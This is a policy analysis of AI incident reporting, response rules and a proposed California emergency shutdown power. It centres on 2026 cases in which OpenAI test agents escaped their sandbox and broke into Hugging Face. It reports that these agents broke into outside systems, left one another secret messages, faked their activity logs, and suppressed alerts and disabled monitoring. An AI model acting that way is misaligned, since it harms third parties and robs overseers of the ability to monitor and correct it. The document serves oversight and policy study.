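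Officials who can only request changes or shut a model down will probably let moderate problems pass and overreact to some serious ones. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. Consequences are necessary when a developer refuses to cooperate, but a review can also help by warning people so they can protect themselves. In spring 2026 Anthropic let about 50 partners use its restricted Mythos model to look for software flaws, and Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser. A government that learns of a new hacking capability could likewise alert hospitals and software companies before a model with that capability becomes widely available.

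### Does anyone have to reduce a reported risk?

Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes SB 53 for not requiring a company to reduce a catastrophic risk, even if the company finds a substantial one in a model that people are already using. The company could report the risk accurately, change nothing and still comply with the law.

A company that promises in its safety framework to stop at a certain level of risk is bound by that promise, but it can rewrite the framework. According to the group, SB 53 doesn't prevent a company from stating in its framework, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks. New York's legislature first passed a bill that would have barred companies from releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state dropped that ban when it aligned the law with California's.

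SB 53's defenders reply that evidence has to come before detailed rules, which is the reasoning behind "trust but verify". Ziosi and her co-authors do not expect SB 53 to be the final law on AI. A California State Assembly committee analysis quotes a warning that waiting too long could make some risks impossible to reduce.

The need for evidence is a good argument against writing detailed technical rules for every developer while the science is immature, but it is a much weaker argument against acting once a company has found a serious danger in one of its own models, because evidence about that model then exists. The legislature could require a company whose model crosses a threshold in its own framework to reduce the risk, or to stop using the model until it has. This would not require the state to choose a test or a safeguard. Any loosening of a threshold would have to apply only to future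 models, so that the company could not escape the duty by rewriting its framework.

Like a duty to disclose, such a duty could lead companies to look less hard for bad news, or to set their thresholds very high. The state would therefore also have to require some minimum testing, which brings back part of the problem of writing rules early.

### Deadlines and the speed of events

| Event or deadline | Time |
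|---|---|
| The Slammer worm infected over 90% of vulnerable computers in 2003 | 10 minutes |
| GAO investigators obtained attack information from each chatbot in 2026 | Under 12 hours |
| Alert about an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California and New York | 24 hours |
| Critical safety incident notice, California's November 2026 proposal | 48 hours |
| Critical safety incident notice, New York | 72 hours |
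| Critical safety incident notice, California today | 15 days |
| Internal-use summary, New York | Up to about 4 months after a test |

The last figure adds the time left in the quarter to the 30 days allowed for the summary after the quarter ends. For a test finished on 1 January, the quarter ends on 31 March and the summary is due on 30 April. Models can change faster than that. Anthropic restricted Mythos to approved partners in April 2026, and by mid-June the government had already cut off public access to a newer model, Fable. If New York's quarterly deadline had applied to Anthropic then, a summary covering April to June would have been due on 30 July.

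Notifying the government can't stop an attack that spreads in minutes, as the Slammer worm did, however short the notice period. Slammer was a simple program that copied itself, whereas an AI agent that has to find its way into each network might take hours or days. Even then, the first defense has to come from the developer's automatic monitoring and the victims' own security. A notice to the government is more useful for later steps, such as warning the next possible victims or checking whether another company's model can do the same thing.

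Shortening a reporting deadline also speeds up only one stage of a response. Suppose a developer takes 5 days to discover an incident and 15 to report it, and the office takes 20 days to review the report and 10 to decide what to do. The response comes 50 days after the incident. California's proposed 48-hour deadline would reduce this to 37 days. Cutting the review from 20 days to 5 would reduce it to 35, but would require more staff or a quicker way of deciding what to do.

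### Deciding the response in advance

An office can save time by deciding how to respond before a report arrives. A *response rule* names a result that developers must report, a threshold, and the step that follows if the result crosses that threshold.

Suppose each developer has to run a test in which an AI agent tries 100 times to break out of a sealed computer system. The rule might look like this:

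| Escapes in 100 attempts | Prescribed step |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | None |
| 2 to 4 | The developer answers written questions and repeats the test with 500 attempts within ten days |
| 5 or more | The developer cuts off internet access for all agents that use the model within 24 hours, until an outside evaluator confirms a fix |

Under the rule, a developer that reports 7 escapes has to cut off the agents' internet access within a day, without weeks of negotiation over whether 7 is a lot.

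The office should choose thresholds that rarely trigger a burdensome step by chance. An agent with a true escape rate of 1% has a 0.3% chance of escaping 5 or more times in 100 independent attempts, which would trigger the strongest step. It has a 26% chance of escaping 2 to 4 times, but that leads only to questions and a longer test. An agent with a true escape rate of 10% has a 98% chance of triggering the strongest step.

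Rules fixed in advance also make it harder for a company to lobby for an exemption, or for an official to single out a company the government dislikes. But a developer could train its model to stay just under a known threshold, so the office would again need to keep some test systems secret. The office could also reserve the right to depart from the rules if it publishes its reasons.

American bank regulators have used such rules for decades. In the 1980s they let many insolvent savings institutions stay open, which raised the eventual cost to taxpayers. Congress responded in 1991 by requiring regulators to take set steps as a bank's capital, which absorbs its losses, falls. If capital drops to 2% of the bank's assets or less, regulators normally have to put the bank into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days. The GAO found in 2011 that the rules had not prevented widespread losses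 to the deposit insurance fund after the 2008 crisis, because capital often falls only after a bank is in serious trouble. An AI rule that applied only after deaths or injuries would have the same flaw, so test results and near misses would be better triggers.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, propose a rule of this kind for AI that automates AI research. The government would set a threshold at which such automation is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed it, the government would give the company incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. They are not sure that slowing AI down would do more good than harm, but argue that this strategy will be impossible unless the government prepares for it now.

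### California's proposed emergency shutdown power

In November 2026 California officials proposed the strongest response in the range, under which the state itself could order a model shut down. The proposal goes further than a bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, that bill would have required certain developers to be able to shut their models down promptly.

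The power would work in five steps:

1. The developer prepares a plan, together with its cloud providers, for halting training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent technical bodies test the plan regularly, partly to check that a model cannot resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers.
2. If something goes wrong, the developer has to contain it first.
3. If the developer cannot or will not do so, and there is evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, state officials order the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat.
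4. The order takes effect immediately. The developer can challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction, but must obey in the meantime.
5. Officials lift the order once the imminent danger has passed. Cal OES then investigates and updates its safety guidance.

Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* describes the preparation in the first step, and UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes most of the safeguards in the later steps. UA.News describes the standard of proof as "compelling evidence". The exact wording of any law will matter, because officials could meet a standard of "credible evidence" much more easily.

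The recommendations are not binding, and California cannot yet issue such an order. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom announced in late November that his administration had drafted legislation. He wanted lawmakers, who return to Sacramento on 7 December, to pass it before he left office. A bill that passes this month would take effect immediately only if two-thirds of each house voted to treat it as urgent. Otherwise the state would gain the power later, under Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, who told CalMatters he wants to put "real shutdown authority into law".

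A federal version would be harder to enact. Representative Ted Lieu has co-introduced a bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, but President Trump opposes binding AI regulation and can veto it. After the November elections, Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted for the act, it would need up to 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that kill switches might attract that much support, though he is less certain of this than of support for other measures, such as stopping the theft of model weights.

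### Would a shutdown power do more good than harm?

A developer that discovers an emergency has a reason to hope it will pass, since every hour offline loses the company customers and money. If the state could order a shutdown, it would not have to depend on the company's willingness to stop. This power might also help even if officials never used it, because a company that knows the state can step in has more reason to contain a problem quickly.

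Whether a particular shutdown is worthwhile depends on how likely the danger is. Leaving out harms that are hard to price, a stop makes sense if:

probability that the danger is real > cost of the stop ÷ (harm if the danger is real × chance that the stop prevents it)

Suppose shutting down a popular model for three days would cost its users and developer $600 million, the feared attack would cause $10 billion in damage, and a shutdown has a 50% chance of preventing it. Officials should stop the model only if they think the danger is more than 12% likely to be real. If they could prevent the attack equally well by disabling only the model's agents, at a cost of $60 million, a probability above 1.2% would be enough. Being able to act on weaker evidence, and doing less damage when they are wrong, is a good reason to require officials to use the least restrictive measure that works.

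An order may affect more people than it covers. The Commerce Department's June order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no way to separate them from American users, so everyone lost access. The advance plans in California's proposal could prevent this if developers have to show that they can disable agents, a single feature or a single group of users without shutting down everything else.

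Some critics doubt that a shutdown would work. Kay (2026), in *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations*, reports that an emergency shutoff might not be technically feasible. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but not a copy that a thief has stolen or a customer has downloaded. California's report acknowledges that models already running on outside servers would be hard to disable. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power* calls a legal kill switch without the technical means to carry it out "a declaration rather than a control". The power to order a shutdown would therefore be most useful for models that have never left the developer's control, including those it uses only internally.

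Officials could also order a shutdown by mistake. Hospitals, banks and power companies may come to rely on a model, and the formula's simple cost figure could miss a patient who dies because a system went down. Cal OES, with one AI science adviser, would struggle to judge a technical emergency within hours. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a mandatory switch would cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. This could happen, for example, if the switch were a remote control that hackers could seize. Having a developer's own employees carry out a shutdown order is much safer in this respect than putting a switch in a government building.

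A government could also misuse the power against a company it dislikes. The Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic in 2026 under a procurement law it had previously used against foreign adversaries, and a federal judge found this was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. California's proposal allows a court challenge, but a developer could lose days of business before a judge ruled. The legislature could limit the damage by making each order expire after 72 hours unless a judge extended it.

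Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that lawmakers have left unclear who may order a shutdown, what it would switch off and when it would be justified. California's proposal partly settles the last two points, but the law should also name the official who decides. The power would be worth having if it came with an expiry date, tested plans for partial shutdowns and a published standard of evidence, but without them California could repeat the Commerce Department's June order.

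### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator that has the power to stop something dangerous may not use it. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a new Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had caused the aircraft's flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Nine days later, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how pilots should respond.

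In early December, FAA analysts estimated that if nobody fixed the software, the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its roughly 45-year lifetime. The FAA left the aircraft flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019, the same software contributed to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which killed 157 people. China and the European Union grounded the 737 MAX within two days, and the FAA followed on 13 March.

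The FAA had the legal power to ground the aircraft, and its staff produced an alarming estimate within about five weeks. Officials still decided to wait, and their own figures help explain why. The analysts estimated 15 crashes in 45 years, or one every three years, for a fleet of about 4,800 aircraft. At that rate, the chance of a crash in the 97 days between the estimate and the Ethiopian disaster would be about 9% for the full fleet, but below 1% for the fewer than 400 aircraft then flying. An official who expected a fix within months could have considered this risk tolerable.

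The estimate also assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly if the software failed. After two crashes in less than five months, that looked far too optimistic. The public did not learn of the estimate until a congressional hearing in December 2019. If foreign regulators had seen it a year earlier, some might have questioned the assumption or grounded the aircraft themselves.

A response rule could have changed the decision, depending on the period over which it counted risk. If the FAA had been required to ground any aircraft type that its analysts expected to have more than one further fatal crash over the fleet's lifetime, the 737 MAX would have stopped flying in December 2018. Airlines would have lost the use of several hundred aircraft for months, but the passengers and crew of Flight 302 would not have died on that aircraft. A rule based on the risk over the next three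 months might not have grounded it at all. An AI office would face the same choice of period with a new model that only a few hundred people use, because the risk may be tiny this month even if it won't be once millions of people use the model.

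## How reporting and review worked in the AI agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, at least one AI agent broke into an organization's computers without the agent's developer noticing for weeks. Aviation officials, by contrast, usually learn of an airliner crash within hours.

The best-known incident that year was the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards switched off. Agents running on those models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents took part. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that investigators traced about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, and that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that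 appeared to be linked to hacking tests. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that Meta disclosed similar events.

### Who told which government what

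| Date in 2026 | From | To | What they said or asked | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 21 July | OpenAI | European Commission | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Formal questions to developers on 29 August |
| By 30 July | Anthropic | European Commission | Its models had entered three organizations' systems | The same |
| 10 August | Cal OES | California State Assembly | OpenAI did not have to report the attack under SB 53 | The governor asked for a wider definition on 18 September |
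| August | Attorneys general of 15 states | OpenAI | A demand for more transparency | Several states opened investigations |
| 29 August | European Commission | AI developers | The first requests for information | The Commission was reviewing the replies in October |
| 10 September | OpenAI | Australian government | Its agents had accessed government websites in June | California cited the intrusion in its lawsuit |
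| Late September | California's attorney general | OpenAI | A subpoena | OpenAI gave answers that the attorney general considers inadequate |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | San Francisco Superior Court | A lawsuit against OpenAI | No ruling yet |

The Commission has said that OpenAI and Anthropic each informed it before they published their accounts. The Commission therefore knew about the Hugging Face attack within 12 days of the first recorded action. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI also told Bloomberg it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but it is not public which ones.

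Australia waited much longer to be notified. OpenAI learned of the June intrusion only in August, at least a month after it happened, and then took at least ten more days to tell the government. A legal reporting deadline could have shortened only the second delay. To shorten the first, OpenAI would have needed to monitor its agents better.

Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed AI agent incidents weeks or months afterward, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to lean toward openness even when unsure how significant an incident is.

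### The EU's first requests for information

News reports have given different accounts of the EU's requests because the Commission sent two sets on the same day. Mondaq dates both to 29 August, 27 days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. One set, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. The other, about safety and security, went to an undisclosed number of developers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has reportedly confirmed that these included makers of some of the world's most advanced models. In October the Swiss news agency AWP linked OpenAI and Anthropic to the requests but did not separate the two sets. A reader could conclude that the EU had questioned more than 30 companies about dangerous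 AI agents, which would greatly exaggerate the size of its safety review.

The questions and replies are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge whether the questions were good. One known subject is how developers monitor models once they are on the market. Questions about that alone would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model. But the requests also covered safety and security more generally, so the AI Office could have asked how companies monitor their agents during tests.

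Virkkunen's comments to the press were mostly about release. She said that companies should not put systems they consider very dangerous on the market, and that competition may push them to sell products they have not tested enough. Both points are reasonable, but acting on them would not have protected Hugging Face, because the danger came from the testing itself.

The EU's system worked better than California's at the reporting stage, since the companies told the Commission directly. The Code of Practice treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable even if nobody is hurt. This rule may be why the companies came forward, but they also knew that the AI Office would be able to fine them from 2 August. They might have told the Commission anyway, since both companies were about to publish.

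### Did California's definition cover the attack?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES's Homeland Security Division, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that lawmakers had not intended SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is true, but this incident was unusual because the company's own model carried out the attack.

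Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require an injury, a death or a catastrophe, and the attack caused none of these. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, divide this kind into three elements, and an incident must meet all three. The table gives the evidence on each, including some that emerged after they wrote in July.

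| Element | Reasons to think the attack met it | Reasons to think it did not |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring | Agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs | The agents may just have used every available means to complete the task |
| This happened outside a test designed to draw out such behavior | The test measured hacking on a set task, not deception or attacks on real companies | OpenAI was deliberately testing for hacking, with safeguards off |
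| It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | Hundreds of agents took part in a real attack that no human had ordered | Nobody was hurt, and the financial harm was limited |

Arnold and Llerena thought the second element was arguably met, but KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the text, which excludes only tests designed to draw out "this behavior", meaning the deception.

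On the first element, they noted that public reports did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. That changed in late August, when METR and Redwood Research published their investigation describing the secret messages and faked logs. Snow had spoken about two weeks earlier, so his answer may have been right on the evidence he had, but it may now need another look.

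The third element is the hardest to meet. A lawyer arguing that the attack met it could quote OpenAI, which called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. But a hacking attack that does little damage is far less serious than one that kills more than 50 people or destroys $1 billion of property. OpenAI probably had no clear duty to report, though the case for one is stronger than Cal OES suggested. If the duty applied, the 15 days ran out by 5 August.

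More fundamentally, Arnold and Llerena argue that it makes little sense to require a report only once a developer knows that a model deceived it or that an incident shows increased risk. Developers often cannot tell until someone has investigated, and governments need incident reports to find out. In this case, the evidence of faked logs came from an investigation that no law required.

Even a compulsory report might have told Cal OES little, because only the form's "short and plain statement" has to describe what happened. Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a statement could leave unanswered:

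- How did OpenAI detect the breach, and how long did that take?
- Had it seen similar incidents before?
- What instructions and incentives did it give the agents?
- How quickly did it alert the organizations affected?
- When does it plan to resume testing, and with what new safeguards?

The question about earlier incidents would have been especially useful, because OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, two months before the attack.

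### Did any notice reach Cal OES?

Snow told the Assembly that the law did not require a report, but whether anyone sent one anyway is not public. Developers can report incidents even when they have no duty to, and so can members of the public. Cal OES's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA) page links to a confidential portal for both.

OpenAI may also have mentioned the attack in an internal-use risk summary, although a company might argue that testing a model is different from using it. The summaries are confidential too.

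This secrecy makes it hard to oversee how the law is carried out. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If she cannot tell, the public is unlikely to be able to. Cal OES could help by stating in its first annual report, due from January 2027, how many notices it received and how many it judged to fall outside the definition. Neither number would expose a trade secret or help an attacker.

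### California's subpoena and lawsuit

The reporting law had produced no known notice, so state officials had to ask for information themselves. In August, City & State PA (2026) reported that 15 states had jointly called for greater transparency from OpenAI. The Iowa Attorney General, a member of the coalition, blamed the attack on a badly managed security test.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further by opening a formal investigation in September and serving a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Some reports date the subpoena to October because he made it public on 1 October (Law360, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*).

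Bonta sued on 16 November. In the complaint, he states that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents by then. If both numbers count the same kind of event, the public had heard about only a third of them.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) makes clear that OpenAI's total of 80 is not a count of successful attacks. The total also depends on what OpenAI counted. An attack by 700 agents could be one loss of control or 700, and an agent that briefly reached the internet might count the same as one that broke into a company, so nobody can compare OpenAI's total with the three organizations Anthropic named. A company that searches its records carefully will also find more incidents than one that does not.

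Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The complaint describes the company's response to the subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). His office says it still does not know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its "detailed questions" (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*).

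### Why the suit relies on older laws

The state makes two claims, neither of which depends on the definition of a critical safety incident. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The second is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

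SB 53 would have been a weaker basis for the case. To sue OpenAI for not reporting the attack, Bonta would have had to argue that the attack met the law's definition of a reportable incident, after another state office had publicly said it did not. SB 53 also has no general requirement that developers keep their agents contained, so to sue under it on other grounds, he would have had to prove that OpenAI broke its own safety framework or made a false statement about catastrophic risk.

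The older laws also offer stronger remedies. Under SB 53 the state can seek only money, but under the older laws it is seeking a court order that would make OpenAI test its models safely, as well as any profits from the alleged misconduct. The penalties are small, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court found 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. It could be much higher if the court counted each customer who saw a misleading statement as a separate violation.

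These laws are so broad that the judge would have to decide what safe testing requires without a technical standard. Enforcing them is also slow. Bonta filed the suit 118 days after OpenAI's disclosure, and a trial could take years.

The case may also affect how openly companies write about their own failures. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. He also cites OpenAI's later research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A cautious lawyer at another developer might now advise against publishing such findings. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that under voluntary reporting, companies that share information face more scrutiny than those that share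 less. Giving every developer the same duty to report would reduce this disadvantage.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI says the California attorney general's suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the company takes the problem seriously and has worked constructively with the attorney general's office. OpenAI also points out that it published a technical report and an independent report, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards.

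No court has ruled on any of the allegations. OpenAI is right that other developers have had similar incidents, and it disclosed many of its own, but neither fact rebuts the claim that it gave the state too little information. A judge could test that claim fairly easily by comparing the subpoena with what OpenAI handed over.

The independent report cannot settle whether OpenAI missed earlier warnings, because the company limited METR and Redwood's review to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had investigated and fixed the problem. The reviewers were skilled and had no financial tie to OpenAI, but they could answer only the questions it had agreed to. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI praised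 their work but said it did not really discuss the company's organizational failures. Those failures are central to the state's case.

Bonta also cites an incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had announced stronger security. An agent in a training run allegedly escaped and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. If that is accurate, OpenAI still needed a quicker way to stop a problem, although it had become much faster at noticing one.

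### Proposed changes to incident reporting

OpenAI was among the first to ask for a stronger law, although its leaders had opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. In August it proposed that SB 53 require developers to monitor models for "potential serious incidents" during training and testing. The company defines these as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

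This would cover the Hugging Face attack and the intrusion into Australian government websites, where the agents reached non-public data. It would probably not cover an agent that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring, because no other organization would be involved. OpenAI separately called for better protection against models that get around internal controls. The quoted proposal requires monitoring, so the state would have to add a duty to report the findings.

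On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to propose changes by 16 November, which was also the day Bonta sued. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* reports that he asked them how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable. He also asked for outside evaluators, independent checks of safety frameworks and an emergency shutdown power. The resulting proposals include widening the definition of an incident and cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours.

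The wider definition would matter more than the shorter deadline, because a deadline has no effect if the law does not require a report. Even with both changes, Cal OES might not have heard about the Hugging Face attack while it was happening. According to KQED, Hugging Face had shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own test. If the 48 hours ran from discovery, as the 15 days do now, they would have started only when OpenAI made that connection.

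The shorter deadline would have been more useful in the Australian case, because OpenAI knew about the intrusion for at least ten days before it told the government. But the notice would have gone to Cal OES in Sacramento, so Australia would have benefited only if the agency had passed on the warning or the law had required OpenAI to alert victims directly.

A wider definition would also produce many more notices. If OpenAI had reported 80 losses of control and an official had spent 10 hours reviewing each, the reviews would have taken 800 hours, nearly half a staff year, for one developer. Cal OES could manage the work by asking for a short notice within 48 hours when an agent reaches someone else's systems, and a periodic list of incidents confined to the company's own systems. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest a simple first notice, with a fuller report once the company has dealt with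 the emergency. They would also let officials adjust the categories by rule, since surprising events may become routine within a year.

Members of Congress have proposed a similar change. *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a federal bill, FRONTIER, with a 72-hour deadline and four triggers for a report, three of which require no actual harm. Such a law would give developers much less room to argue that an intrusion was too harmless to report.

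On 4 September, three state lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois called on AI developers to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Companies could adopt a pact before any of these laws pass, but officials could enforce it only if it became part of the companies' legally binding safety frameworks.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He has an interest in that conclusion, and nobody can test it. Newsom's office replies that the state designed SB 53 to be updated as threats change. The incidents will be a good test of that claim, because the state now has the kind of evidence it said it was waiting for.

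### Where the four steps worked and failed

The table places the events of 2026 in the four steps from danger to response: coverage, truthfulness, detection and action.

| Step | What worked | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | EU rules covered serious cybersecurity breaches, and both companies informed the Commission | Cal OES concluded that SB 53 did not require a report |
| Truthfulness | OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed attacks by their own models | OpenAI missed the Australian intrusion for at least a month, and California alleges that it withheld details of most losses of control |
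| Detection | METR and Redwood found the secret messages and faked logs | OpenAI's limits kept them from examining its earlier warnings and its response |
| Action | The EU sent formal questions within 39 days of OpenAI's disclosure, and California sued | California had no quick way to require safer testing |

The Australian intrusion belongs under truthfulness even if OpenAI was sincere, because the company did not yet know about it in July and a report written then would have left it out.

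Detection was easier in the Hugging Face case than it will usually be. The victim noticed the attack and announced it, so officials did not have to find a warning buried in a long report. When an agent gets around controls inside its developer's own network, there is no outside victim to report it, and officials will depend much more on what the developer tells them.

The European Commission can require changes itself once an evaluation confirms a serious risk, whereas California Attorney General Rob Bonta has to persuade a judge first. This difference in legal power has become more important since the attack.
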